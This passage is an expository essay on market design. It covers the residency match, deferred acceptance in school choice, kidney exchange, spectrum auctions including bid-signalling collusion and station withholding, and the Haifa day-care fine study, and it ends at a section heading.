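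The medical associations then tried a clearinghouse, starting with a trial run for 1950–51. Students ranked hospitals, hospitals sorted students into groups, and a central office matched them in a fixed order: students' first choices with hospitals' first groups, then first choices with second groups, then second choices with first groups, and so on. Student representatives noticed that ranking hospitals honestly could hurt a student. Someone who didn't get their first choice could also lose a place at their second, even if that hospital had put them in its top group, because it had already filled up. The organisers replaced the algorithm before the first real match, in 1951–52. Participation was voluntary, but over 95% of eligible students and hospitals took part, and the clearinghouse was still running when Roth studied it three decades later.

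### Deferred acceptance

Roth showed that the replacement algorithm always gives the same result as a simpler one that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, unaware that doctors had been using its equivalent for ten years. It is called *deferred acceptance*. For pupils and schools, it works like this:

1. Each pupil applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally holds its highest-ranked applicants, up to the number of seats it has, and rejects the rest.
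2. Each rejected pupil applies to the next school on their list. Each school compares the new applicants with those it is holding, keeps the highest-ranked of them all, and rejects the rest.
3. Step 2 repeats until no school rejects anyone, or the rejected pupils have no schools left to try. Only then do the places become final.

Until 2005 Boston used a rule that differed only in that the places a school gave out in each round were final immediately. Suppose three schools have one seat each, and three pupils rank them honestly.

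| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | Elm | Oak | Ash |
| Hugo | Elm | Oak | Ash |
| Iris | Oak | Ash | Elm |

Elm's priority order is Hugo, Gita, Iris. Oak's is Gita, Iris, Hugo. Ash's is Gita, Hugo, Iris.

| Round | Boston rule | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elm admits Hugo and rejects Gita. Oak admits Iris. | Elm holds Hugo and rejects Gita. Oak holds Iris. |
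| 2 | Gita tries Oak, which is full. | Gita applies to Oak, which holds her and rejects Iris. |
| 3 | Ash admits Gita. | Iris applies to Ash, which holds her. |
| Result | Hugo at Elm, Iris at Oak, Gita at Ash | Hugo at Elm, Gita at Oak, Iris at Ash |

Under the Boston rule, Gita gets her last choice because she ranked the schools honestly. She has the highest priority at Oak and would have got in by listing it first. Under deferred acceptance, she can list Elm first and still get into Oak if Elm rejects her. Iris does better under the Boston rule, as long as Gita is honest.

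The Boston rule also looks better in official statistics, because it gives two of the three pupils their first choice, while deferred acceptance gives only Hugo his. If Gita learns to list Oak first, the Boston rule produces the same assignment as deferred acceptance, but the city can still report that two of the three pupils got the school they listed first.

### Stability, and who can safely be honest

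The Boston result assigns Gita to Ash and Iris to Oak, although Gita prefers Oak and Oak ranks her above Iris. A matching is *stable* if it contains no pair like Gita and Oak and nobody has a partner they find unacceptable. In a voluntary market, an unstable matching gives people a reason to make their own arrangements outside it. Roth argued that stability explains why the doctors' clearinghouse lasted when earlier attempts to bring order to the market had failed. Starting in the 1960s, some British regions matched medical graduates using rules of the same family as Boston's. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues note in *The Boston Public School Match* that participants gamed every one of these rules and the regions abandoned them.

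Several matchings can be stable, and the side that proposes gets the one it likes best. Suppose Jon prefers City hospital and Kim prefers Lake, while City prefers Kim and Lake prefers Jon. If the graduates propose, each gets their first choice. If the hospitals propose, City offers its post to Kim and Lake to Jon, and both graduates get their second choice.

Jon can do better by lying. If he lists only City, he turns down Lake, which then makes an offer to Kim. Kim drops City for Lake, and City makes Jon an offer. If City had not wanted him, he would have ended up with nothing. When the graduates propose, Jon has no reason to lie, because a rejection from City never hurts his chances at Lake, which will compare him with its other applicants whenever he applies. Telling the truth is therefore a dominant strategy for the proposing side. This does not contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem,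 since each applicant cares only about their own place.

When the graduates propose, truth-telling is not a dominant strategy for the hospitals. City, for example, can get Kim by refusing everyone else. Roth proved that no stable procedure makes truth-telling a dominant strategy for everyone. A hospital with several posts may gain from misreporting under any stable procedure, even one in which the hospitals propose.

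The doctors' clearinghouse used an algorithm that gave hospitals their best stable matching and students their worst. The clearinghouse also wrongly told students in its literature that an honest list was always their best one. Some doctors defended the bias towards hospitals because they feared that favouring students would draw even more graduates away from rural and inner-city hospitals. Roth showed that it would not, at least when everyone ranks their options without ties, because every stable matching fills the same posts.

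### The redesign of the 1990s

In the mid-1990s medical students began to suspect that the match was working against them and to discuss how to game it. In 1995 the board of the match commissioned a new algorithm in which applicants make the proposals, and first used it in March 1998. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians*, by Roth and Peranson, describes how they built and tested it.

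Married couples caused much of the difficulty. About 4% of applicants were looking for two posts near each other. A hospital might reject a good candidate in favour of one member of a couple, then lose that member because their partner had been turned away elsewhere. The hospital would then regret the rejection, which never happens in the simple model. Roth had shown in 1984 that a market with couples may have no stable matching at all. The new algorithm admits applicants one at a time and repairs each instability as it arises. It adds couples last because tests showed that this order was least likely to cause loops. Although the algorithm could fail in theory, it found a stable matching in every past year that Roth and Peranson tried.

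In reruns of the matches from 1987 and 1993–96, the switch changed the result for only 14 to 21 applicants a year out of more than 20,000. Of the 91 affected over the five years, 65 did better and 26 did worse. The two algorithms gave nearly the same results because applicants interview at only a few hospitals, which leaves little room for more than one stable matching. For the same reason, hardly anyone could have gained by gaming either algorithm. The students' complaint was correct in theory but concerned very few applicants, though for those few the choice of algorithm could decide which city they lived in.

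### New York and Boston

New York's high schools had a problem much like the one doctors faced in the 1940s. In 2002–03 almost 100,000 pupils could each apply to five of more than 500 programmes. The schools sent out three rounds of letters, and pupils could hold one offer and one place on a waiting list while they hoped for something better. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth report in *The New York City High School Match* that only about 50,000 pupils received an offer in the first round, and 17,000 of those had several. About 30,000 ended up at a school they had not listed. Schools could also see where each applicant had ranked them, and some took only those who had put them first. Others hid seats from the city to fill later with pupils they preferred.

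The three economists helped the city to replace this in 2003–04 with deferred acceptance, in which pupils propose, rank up to 12 programmes and receive a single offer. They reported that the number of pupils placed at a school they had not chosen fell from about 30,000 to about 3,000. Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017), in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*, later followed individual pupils through both systems and found a smaller drop, though still a large one:

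| | 2002–03 | 2003–04 |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils followed | 70,358 | 66,921 |
| Placed by officials in the last round | 26,098 (37%) | 7,143 (11%) |
| Enrolled at a different city school from the one assigned | 18.6% | 11.4% |
| Left the city's public schools | 8.5% | 6.4% |
| Average distance to assigned school | 3.36 miles | 4.05 miles |

The longer journeys are partly a sign of success, because officials used to send unassigned pupils to whatever school was near home. Test scores and graduation rates rose among the pupils most likely to have been placed that way before.

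Most of the improvement came from processing offers fully. In simulations on the new system's data, limiting pupils to five choices left about a quarter without a place in the main round. Letting them list 12 but stopping after three rounds of proposals left about half without one. Refining the matching algorithm further would have added very little by comparison.

Under New York's version, pupils can still sometimes lose out by ranking schools honestly. The form has only 12 lines, so someone who likes 15 popular schools has to think about which ones to leave out. Over 22,000 pupils used all 12 lines in the first year. The city also kept an old rule that guaranteed the top 2% of readers a place at certain programmes, but only if they ranked the programme first.

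Boston already had a central match, so it had no such congestion, but families there faced the same problem as Gita. The school district advised parents to consider less popular schools for a better chance of getting their "first choice", and a parents' group in the west of the city taught its members to name a safe second choice. The Lyndon school had 50 places, and 151 families ranked it first while only 45 ranked it second.

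Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, looked for families who did not know how to rank schools strategically. A school with more first-choice applicants than seats fills up in the first round, so listing one second is always a mistake. Of 15,135 pupils in the 2001–02 data, 2,910 (19%) listed such schools as both their first and second choices, and 27% of those pupils got none of their choices, compared with 5–8% of pupils overall. Deleting the wasted second choice would have given 63 of them a place. That is a lower bound on the harm, because it counts only one kind of mistake and one way to correct it.

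These findings helped persuade the Boston School Committee to adopt deferred acceptance in July 2005. The argument was mainly about fairness, because the reform removed the advantage of parents who had studied the rules. It was unlikely to cut the number of disappointed pupils by much, since the number of seats stayed the same and a place gained by one family is usually lost by another.

### More good schools

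The New York designers ended their first report by saying the city "needs more good schools". Average achievement at its schools barely changed between 2002–03 and 2003–04. To estimate how much any reassignment of pupils could achieve, Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and Walters (2026), in *Who Gets What in Education*, simulated a planner who ignored families' preferences and used their estimates of each school's effect on each pupil. With the number of seats at each school fixed, this planner could raise average maths scores by only 0.09 standard deviations, and more than 40% of pupils would have to travel over ten miles to school.

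The gain is small because schools that are good for one pupil are mostly good for all pupils. The variance in schools' overall quality is about ten times the variance in how well they suit particular pupils, so moving one child into a good school mostly means moving another out. Closing the weakest 13% of schools and adding their seats to the best ones would raise scores by as much as the planner could. New York closed roughly that share between 2008 and 2017. The estimate assumes that a good school stays as good when it expands and takes different pupils, which may be optimistic. If the seats went to all the remaining schools instead, the city would have to close many more schools to get the same gain.

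Families' rankings of schools were only weakly related to how much a school taught its pupils, since parents also care about distance and who the other pupils are. Deferred acceptance assigns pupils using those rankings, whether or not they lead to better results.

### People who lie when honesty is best

Some applicants misstate their preferences even when they cannot gain by it. For *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) recruited 1,714 medical students who had just been through the real match. The students did a similar matching task with money at stake, and 23% submitted a false ranking. A laboratory task might confuse people in ways that a career decision would not, but Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer found the same thing in the Israeli match for graduate programmes in psychology. Some programmes offered places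 both with and without a scholarship. Nearly a fifth of the applicants to these programmes ranked the unfunded place above the funded one, or left the funded one out.

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, offers an explanation. A truthful strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at any point where a participant might first depart from it, the worst possible outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best possible outcome of lying. Vickrey's sealed-bid auction fails this test. A bidder who values the item at 10 and bids 10 may lose and gain nothing, while one who bids 8 may win at a price of 2 and gain 8. To see that honesty is better, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. The choice is easier in an auction where the price rises until only one bidder is left, because quitting at 8 always gains nothing and staying in until 10 can't do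 worse.

Li tested the idea in the laboratory with a game in which players take prizes in order of priority. When players submitted rankings in advance, more than a third of the games ended differently than they would have under honest play, compared with fewer than a tenth when players picked from the remaining prizes on their turn.

Deferred acceptance fails Li's test too. Iris might end up at Elm, her last choice, if she is honest, but might get Ash, her second choice, if she lists it first. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that in general no stable procedure can make honesty obviously safe. The exception is a market in which all the schools rank pupils in the same order, as New York's selective exam schools do. Their applicants could choose in turn, in order of test score. Elsewhere, applicants have to trust someone who tells them that honesty is safe, which is harder when officials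 gave the opposite advice a few years earlier.

### Kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to give one but whose blood or tissue type does not match. In a *swap* between two such pairs, each donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient. Three pairs can do the same in a circle. Surgeons normally operate on everyone at about the same time, because a donor could otherwise back out once their relative or friend had received a kidney, and no court would enforce the promise. The number of operating theatres therefore limits the size of a swap.

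A *chain* avoids this limit. It starts with a donor who has no particular patient in mind and gives to the patient in one pair. That pair's donor gives to the patient in the next pair, and so on. Each pair receives a kidney before it gives one, so if a donor backs out, the next pair misses that transplant but still has its own donor to trade with. Chains can therefore run for months.

The transplant surgeon Felix Rapaport proposed kidney swaps in 1986, and surgeons in South Korea carried them out from 1991. Economists later used matching theory to organise exchanges among many patient-donor pairs. Boston had considered an alternative to deferred acceptance called *top trading cycles*, in which each pupil points to their favourite school and each school points to the pupil with the highest priority there. This always creates at least one loop, and each pupil in a loop gets the school they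 are pointing to, in effect by trading priorities. In 2004, Roth, Sönmez and Ünver proposed applying a version of this to patients and donors, and Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues record that the proposal led to the New England Program for Kidney Exchange. By the early 2020s, exchanges accounted for more than 1,000 of the roughly 6,000 kidney transplants from living donors in the United States each year, while about 90,000 people were on the waiting list.

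Hospitals hold most of the hidden information here. A laboratory can check blood and tissue types, but a national exchange does not know about a pair until a hospital enrols it. Suppose pairs 1 and 2 are at the same hospital, and pairs 3 and 4 are at other hospitals. Pairs 1 and 2 could swap with each other, but pair 1 could also swap with pair 3, and pair 2 with pair 4. An exchange that knew about all four pairs would arrange four transplants. If the hospital swaps pairs 1 and 2 itself, only two transplants take place, because pairs 3 and 4 cannot swap with each other.

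The hospital's own patients get two kidneys either way, and an in-house swap avoids the exchange's fees, extra tests and delays. Without pair 4, the hospital might lose a transplant by sharing, because the exchange could match pair 1 with pair 3 and leave pair 2 waiting. So hospitals tend to keep the easy-to-match pairs and enrol the hard-to-match ones, much as New York's schools held back seats.

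*Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) found that hospitals arranged about 62% of American kidney exchange transplants internally. It estimated that a market without this fragmentation would produce 30% to 63% more exchange transplants. Most hospitals have too few patient-donor pairs to find good matches on their own, and they often give a type O kidney, which almost anyone could take, to a patient who could have accepted another type.

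The proposed remedy works like a VCG payment made in transplants instead of money. For each pair it enrols, a hospital earns points equal to the number of extra transplants the pair makes possible across the exchange, and it spends points when its patients receive kidneys. A pair with an O donor and an easily matched patient earns many points, while a pair that needs an O kidney and offers a less useful one earns almost none. Points alone would not be enough, because hospitals pay the exchange's fees while patients and insurers get most of the benefit, so the plan also has insurers cover the fees. The alternative is to require hospitals to enrol every pair, which would mean detecting the pairs they withheld.

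## Selling radio spectrum by auction

Governments can charge for radio spectrum, unlike school places or kidneys, but the United States began to do so only in 1994. A spectrum licence is the right to transmit on a band of frequencies in a particular area. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues American licences, used to choose among applicants at hearings. Once mobile phone licences became valuable, the hearings and resulting lawsuits took years, so Congress replaced the hearings with lotteries in 1982. Winning meant a windfall, so nearly 400,000 applications arrived. McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie point out in *The Greatest Auction in History* that a lottery gives a licence to the firm that values it most only by accident. Resale corrected the results slowly, and ownership of cellular spectrum was still fragmented twelve years later.

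The economist Ronald Coase had proposed selling spectrum in 1959. Congress agreed in August 1993, partly because the lotteries were failing and partly, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2024), because the government needed revenue.

### Licences that depend on one another

Vickrey's argument for the second-price auction concerns one item, which is worth a fixed amount to each bidder. The FCC had thousands of licences to sell, and the value of each depended on who won the others. A phone company wants adjoining areas so that its customers can use their phones as they travel, but two bands in the same city may be substitutes. Suppose a firm values two licences at $1 million each, or $3 million together. If the FCC sells them one after the other, the firm might pay $2 million for the first, hoping to get the second for less than $1 million. If the price of the second then climbs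 above $2 million, the firm should stop bidding, which leaves it with a licence that cost twice what it is worth alone. Economists call this the *exposure problem*.

The FCC could not avoid the problem by packaging the licences itself, because it did not know which packages made sense. The phone company GTE, for example, had assembled a set of licences across the Southwest that looked strange but followed the interstate highways.

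The bidders were also unsure what the licences were worth, because nobody knew how many people would buy the new services. In a sealed-bid sale, the winner tends to be whoever has overestimated the most, so sensible firms bid cautiously. In an open auction, each firm can see what the others are willing to pay and can bid with more confidence, which raises prices on average.

### New Zealand's second-price tenders

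New Zealand's Radiocommunications Act of 1989 created property rights in spectrum, and the government at first sold them by sealed tender under Vickrey's rule. It set no reserve price, or minimum sale price. In the two best-known results, reported in McMillan's *Selling Spectrum Rights* (1994), one winner bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000.

The rule had worked as the theory predicted, but these sales had hardly any competition to raise the runner-up's bid, which set the price. Charging the winners their own bids would not have raised NZ$7 million either, because a firm with such weak rivals would have bid far less under that rule.

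A reserve price would have helped. It acts like one more rival bid, so truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy. If bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller facing one bidder gets nothing without a reserve and 1/4 on average with a reserve of 1/2. With two bidders, the same reserve raises average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12, and with ten it makes almost no difference. The drawback is that the item sometimes goes unsold, which happens half the time with one bidder and a reserve of 1/2.

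The tenders also brought the government bad publicity. A second-price sale makes public how much more the winner was willing to pay than it paid, and McAfee notes in *Auction Design for the Real World* that the public concludes the state sold its property for less than it was worth. McAfee advises setting a reserve price when competition is likely to be weak, and never using second-price auctions.

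A sale of seven similar television licences had a different fault. Firms had to submit separate sealed bids for the licences at the same time, so a firm that wanted only one had to guess which to bid on, and risked winning several or none. The Totalisator Agency Board bid NZ$401,000 for each of six licences and won one, for NZ$100,000. It did not bid on the seventh, which NZ$401,000 would have won easily. Sky Network TV paid NZ$401,000 for each of its four licences. Honest bidding is not a dominant strategy when the items are substitutes, and a reserve price would not have fixed this problem.

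The government switched from tenders to auctions in 1996, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*. By 2000 it was setting reserve prices, although they were low. Vodafone paid about NZ$4 million for one right with a reserve of NZ$10,000.

### The American design

The FCC had never run an auction and had a year to design and start one. It hired John McMillan as an adviser. The large phone companies also hired economists, including Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee, to file comments on the design and help them bid. McAfee and colleagues write that the academics generally refused to defend a client's interests against the public's. This is the participants' own judgment, but their clients' aims did differ, which made it harder for any one client to capture the process. MCI, for example, was the only big telephone company without spectrum, and it argued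 for a single national licence.

Most of the economists at first favoured selling the licences one at a time, as art auctioneers do. They could not agree on the order, because every order helped some firms and hurt others. A sequential auction had also gone badly in 1981, when RCA sold seven similar satellite transponders and the first went for $14.4 million but the sixth for $10.7 million. The first buyer sued, and the FCC annulled the sale.

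The FCC chose a *simultaneous multiple-round auction* instead. Firms bid in rounds, with every licence open at once. After each round the FCC announces the highest bid on each licence and sets a minimum for the next, typically 5% to 15% higher. No licence is sold until a round passes without a new bid on any of them, so a firm that finds one group of licences too expensive can switch to another. If a firm withdraws a high bid and the licence later sells for less, it owes the difference. Australia had no such penalty when it sold satellite television licences, and bidders put in many bids without deposits and then dropped the highest ones. The price of one licence fell from A$212 million to A$117 million.

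Under this design, every bidder would do best to wait and see what the others were willing to pay, but if they all waited, there would be no bids. Milgrom and Wilson solved this problem with the *activity rule*. In each round, a bidder must hold the high bid or make a new bid on a set fraction of the licences it hopes to win. Otherwise, it is limited to fewer licences in later rounds. Under a 50% rule, a firm that wants twelve licences must be active on at least six.

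The required fraction has to rise during the auction. Suppose ten licences are for sale and bidders hope to win thirty between them. If each bidder needs to be active on only a third of its target, ten high bids are enough to keep everyone eligible, and bidding can stall while demand is still three times supply. Requiring 100% from the start would prevent this but make it hard for bidders to switch between groups of licences. In its first auctions, the FCC raised the fraction from 33% to 67% and then to 100%.

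The first auction, for ten nationwide paging licences, opened on 25 July 1994. The winning bids came to $617 million before discounts, and five licences of the same size went for exactly $80 million each. The broadband phone licences that followed drew bids of $17 billion, by McAfee's count. *Auctioning the Airwaves* reports that official forecasts for the auctions had ranged from $1.3 billion to $12.6 billion.

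High revenue does not prove that the licences went to the right firms, since a monopolist can also earn more by selling too little. The second paging auction, in which the FCC sold thirty regional licences, provides better evidence. Four bidders each assembled a national network on a single frequency, and similar licences again sold for similar prices.

Congress had also told the FCC to spread licences among small firms and firms owned by women or minorities. The FCC gave such firms a 25% discount in the first auction, but none of them won. In the second it raised the discount to 40%, and they won every licence that carried it. Some of these firms seem to have been formed to claim the discount. They also bid so high that, even with the discount, they paid only slightly less than other buyers for similar licences.

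### Signals in the bids

The open bidding and late finish that helped firms find the right licences also helped them bargain with each other. Suppose two firms each value either of two licences at $60 million. If they compete for both, each price rises to about $60 million and neither firm profits. If each leaves one licence to the other, they pay almost nothing, but they need a way to agree on who gets which.

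Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, found such messages in the bids themselves. They studied an auction of 1,479 phone licences that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. Each local market had a number. In market 378, Rochester, Minnesota, the phone companies US West and McLeod were outbidding each other. In round 59, US West bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, on which McLeod had held the high bid since round 24. McLeod had to raise its bid from $287,000 to $345,000 to get it back. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, US West bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's licences, in Marshalltown. McLeod then gave up on Rochester.

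Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids and confirmed 37 such cases of retaliation, 23 of them with market numbers in the bids. The retaliating firm got the licence it wanted in 19. The direct cost to the government looks small. A comparison with the prices of similar licences suggests a loss of $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised over $2 billion.

Six firms signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum. On the two frequency blocks open to all bidders, they paid $3.06 per inhabitant and the other firms paid $4.41, after adjustments for the features of each market and for Sprint, a rival that paid unusually high prices. On the third block, which was reserved for small firms and more competitive, the adjusted gap was only $0.24. Cramton and Schwartz stress that the evidence is circumstantial, and firms that signal may get bargains for other reasons. The comparison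 may also miss most of the effect, because a firm that fears retaliation may never bid.

The FCC responded with *click-box bidding*, in which bidders choose how many increments to add and cannot type in an amount. This stopped them from sending messages in the last three digits of their bids, but they could still retaliate without a code. In the same auction, NorthCoast and NextWave had clashed over Canton, Ohio, and just afterwards NorthCoast had punished NextWave by bidding on a licence in Harrisburg that NextWave had held for a hundred rounds.

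Hiding the bidders' names makes retaliation harder. In the first auction the FCC replaced names with numbers, but firms bid from booths in the same place and could easily identify each other. Cramton and Schwartz put more weight on competition than on hiding names, and suggested giving small firms their discounts on all three blocks. Klemperer (2002) has similar priorities, arguing that preventing collusion and attracting bidders matter more in practice than most of auction theory.

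### Buying channels back from broadcasters

By 2010 phone companies wanted more spectrum, and television stations held much of it, although only about 10% of households with a television watched broadcasts over the air. The FCC did not know how little each station would accept to give up its channel. Congress let the agency find out through an *incentive auction*, which ran in 2016–17. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked.

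The first part was a *reverse auction*, in which the FCC was the buyer. The FCC set a high starting price for each station, based on how many people the station reached and how many other stations its signal could interfere with. It then lowered all the prices together. At each price a station could stay in or withdraw and keep broadcasting. The FCC had to find a channel for every station that withdrew. When it could no longer fit a station in, it froze that station's price and bought it out at that price.

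The second part was *repacking*, in which the FCC moved the remaining stations to lower channels to offer phone companies one continuous block nationwide. Nearby stations cannot share a channel or use adjacent ones, so every station that withdraws changes which channels its neighbours can use. Checking whether one more station would fit was so hard that the FCC sometimes had to pause the auction while its software worked.

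The third part was a *forward auction*, in which phone companies bid for the cleared spectrum at rising prices. If their offers did not cover what the stations wanted, the FCC lowered its target and went back to the stations. This happened three times.

| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Stations asked | Phone companies offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
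| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

The stations' total price fell so steeply because, with a lower target, the FCC didn't need to buy the most expensive ones. Of 2,194 eligible stations, 175 sold. Of these, 145 gave up their channels and 30 moved to less valuable bands. Bids for particular frequencies brought the proceeds to $19.8 billion. Fortune (2017) reported that more than $10 billion of this would go to broadcasters, more than $6 billion to reducing the federal deficit, and up to $1.75 billion to moving costs. Phone companies got 70 of the 84 MHz, and the FCC left the other 14 open for unlicensed devices.

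### Owners with several stations

An owner with one station should stay in the auction until the price falls to what the station is worth to them. This strategy is "obviously" dominant in Li's sense, but the proof assumes that no one owns more than one station.

Doraszelski and colleagues show what can go wrong, using an example with three stations, only one of which can stay on the air. Prices start at 900, and one firm owns both stations A and B.

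| | Worth to its owner | If everyone is honest | If the firm withholds B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station A | 100 | sells for 500 | sells for 900 |
| Station B | 300 | sells for 500 | stays on the air |
| Station C (another owner) | 500 | stays on the air | sells for 900 |
| Gain to the owner of A and B | | 600 | 800 |
| Government pays | | 1,000 | 1,800 |

When everyone is honest, C withdraws at 500 and takes the only channel, so the price for A and B freezes at 500. If the firm withdraws B at the start, B takes the channel and the price freezes at 900. The government buys two stations either way, but pays 80% more when the firm withdraws B.

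Private equity firms bought 48 stations after the FCC announced the auction. They sold only 40% of these stations in the auction and most of the rest at a loss soon afterwards, as one would expect if they had held some back on purpose. Independently owned stations took part at a higher rate than those in chains (54% compared with 40%), although the FCC had welcomed such investors because it worried that sentimental owners would refuse.

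To estimate the cost, Doraszelski and colleagues valued each station from its finances and simulated the auction with and without withholding. In one simulated outcome in Philadelphia, the private equity firm NRJ withholds a tiny station, giving up a profit of $41 million, and earns an extra $52 million on a larger one. Across the country, withholding raised payments by 13.5%, or $0.33 billion, when the target was 84 MHz, and by 42.4%, or $6.7 billion, when it was 126 MHz. Owners of single stations gained almost as much in percentage terms, since they received the higher prices too. Withholding only about 30 to 40 stations produced these increases.

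The percentages are more believable than the dollar figures. The model predicts payments of $2.8 billion at 84 MHz, but the FCC paid $10.1 billion. Part of the gap arises because the model assumes that every eligible station takes part. With only the real participants, predicted payments rise to $4.8 billion and the effect of withholding falls to 9.8%. The model also leaves out owners who withhold a station in one city to raise prices in a neighboring one, so the true effect could be larger. Because the model simulates owners' incentives, it does not establish what any owner did.

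Withholding is most profitable when a firm holds back a minor station to raise the price of a major one. Doraszelski and colleagues propose a small rule change that would have required an owner who withholds a station to also withhold any it owns that the FCC's pricing formula rates more highly. In the simulations, this cuts the extra payments by 71% at the final target and 89% at the first.

### Theory as a guide

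McAfee and colleagues conclude that theory is "a guide, not a destination". The economists never proved that their auction was the best possible. They used theory to find out which details mattered, and then had to get them right. One such detail was how much bids should rise in each round. Milgrom argued that large steps do little harm, because a step of 10% gives a licence to the wrong bidder only when the top two bidders' valuations are within 10% of each other, and the loss is then at most 10%. The expected loss is therefore around 1%, while halving the step would double the length of the auction. The FCC was not persuaded, and instead adjusted the steps to the amount of competition.

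Other details became clear only once auctions were run. The activity rule at first counted all licences equally, whatever their size. The FCC soon began to weight them by population and bandwidth, but that did not suit Mexico, where the capital would have outweighed everything else. The Mexican auction gave its areas rounded weights from 1 to 24, so that a firm priced out of Mexico City could move to a group of smaller areas.

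The FCC was free to experiment because it had no auction procedure to defend. McAfee and colleagues contrast it with the Department of the Interior, which kept selling offshore oil tracts by simultaneous sealed bids, as many as 150 at a time, despite that method's known flaws. Simulation can reveal some faults before a sale begins. Doraszelski and colleagues released the first public version of their study during the incentive auction, too late to change the rules, but they relied on data that anyone could have bought beforehand.

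## A fine that made parents later, and the objections to designed incentives

The theory behind auctions and matching takes people's motives as given. If a designer adds a penalty and changes nothing else, people should do less of whatever it penalises. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested this prediction at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, and found the opposite.

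The centres closed at 4 p.m. The contract with parents gave the hours but set no penalty for lateness. When a parent was late, a teacher waited with the child. In 1998 the researchers counted late pickups for four weeks. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice that parents who came more than 10 minutes late would pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, on top of the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The other four centres, which had no fine, served as a control group. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without giving a reason.

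| Late pickups per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled over a few weeks and stayed high for the four weeks after the fine ended. All six centres had more late pickups at the end than at the start.

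### A price, or news about the owner

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. In the first, parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a favour that they should not abuse. Once lateness cost 10 shekels, the waiting became a service like any other, and parents bought as much of it as they wanted. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high after the fine ended. To explain that, the researchers had to add a further social norm: "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

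The other explanation relies on the owner's private information about how harshly she is prepared to treat late parents, rather than on a sense of duty. Suppose a strict owner would expel a child and a mild one would at most charge a fine. Parents who cannot tell which kind they face stay just punctual enough that neither kind finds it worth acting. An owner who introduces a small fine reveals that she is mild. If being late is worth more than 10 shekels to the parents, they then come as late as they like, and they continue after the fine is cancelled because they still know she is mild.

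The data fit both accounts, and the researchers say they cannot rule out either, but they cite another of their experiments in support of the first. They paid people 60 shekels to take part and gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. Those also promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra. This experiment had no lenient owner, though such a tiny payment may have suggested that the answers did not matter much.

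The economist Ariel Rubinstein, in remarks quoted by Econlib, complained that behavioural economists accept "sexy" results without enough criticism, and gave the day-care paper as an example. Gneezy and Rustichini then repeated the study with changes he had suggested, such as letting him telephone the managers. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) reports the same result at ten centres over 18 weeks. Lateness rose further when the fine ended, and the families who had been late most often at the start increased their lateness the most. In online surveys that describe a similar situation, respondents instead say that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. But people may not know, or may not admit, how they would behave at a real day-care centre.

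### When payment displaces duty

When people lose a moral motive after a payment or penalty is introduced, economists call it *crowding out*. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) surveyed fifty experiments and found crowding out common. The reverse, *crowding in*, also happens, but less often. The paper identifies four ways an incentive can change motives. People may infer something about whoever introduced it, or take it as a hint about what behaviour suits the situation. They may resent being controlled. Over time, the incentive may also change what they want. The two day-care explanations correspond to the first two.

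A fine in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine reduced late pickups, as the standard theory predicts. The town's 32 after-school centres began fining late parents in January 2013. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) estimate that late pickups fell from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, or by about 40%.

The French fine differed from the Israeli one in several ways. It rose with the length of the delay and with family income, from €1 to €10 per quarter-hour, so an hour's delay cost a rich family €40. The town also warned that it might exclude the children of persistent offenders, without saying exactly when, so parents could not assume a fine was the worst penalty they faced. A working group that included parents and staff had spent a year on the rules, and the town justified them by citing the staff's right to go home on time.

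Deschamps and Pénin credit all these features, but they studied only one town, so they cannot separate the features' effects. They also had no control group, and only 11 of the centres had kept usable records for 2012. At three of those 11, lateness rose between January–May 2012 and the same months of 2013.

The size of a payment also matters. Early research on blood donation, reviewed by Deschamps and Pénin, found that moderate payments reduced the amount students gave, while larger ones raised it again. Suppose that having a fine at all adds eight late pickups a week, and that each 5 shekels of the fine prevents one. A fine of 10 shekels then raises lateness by six pickups, a fine of 40 leaves it unchanged, and only a larger fine reduces it. The designer should therefore charge either more than 40 shekels or nothing. Bowles and Hwang (2007), in *Social Preferences and Public Economics*,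 treat the choice of the best incentive under such conditions as a mechanism design problem.

### Moral choices in technical details

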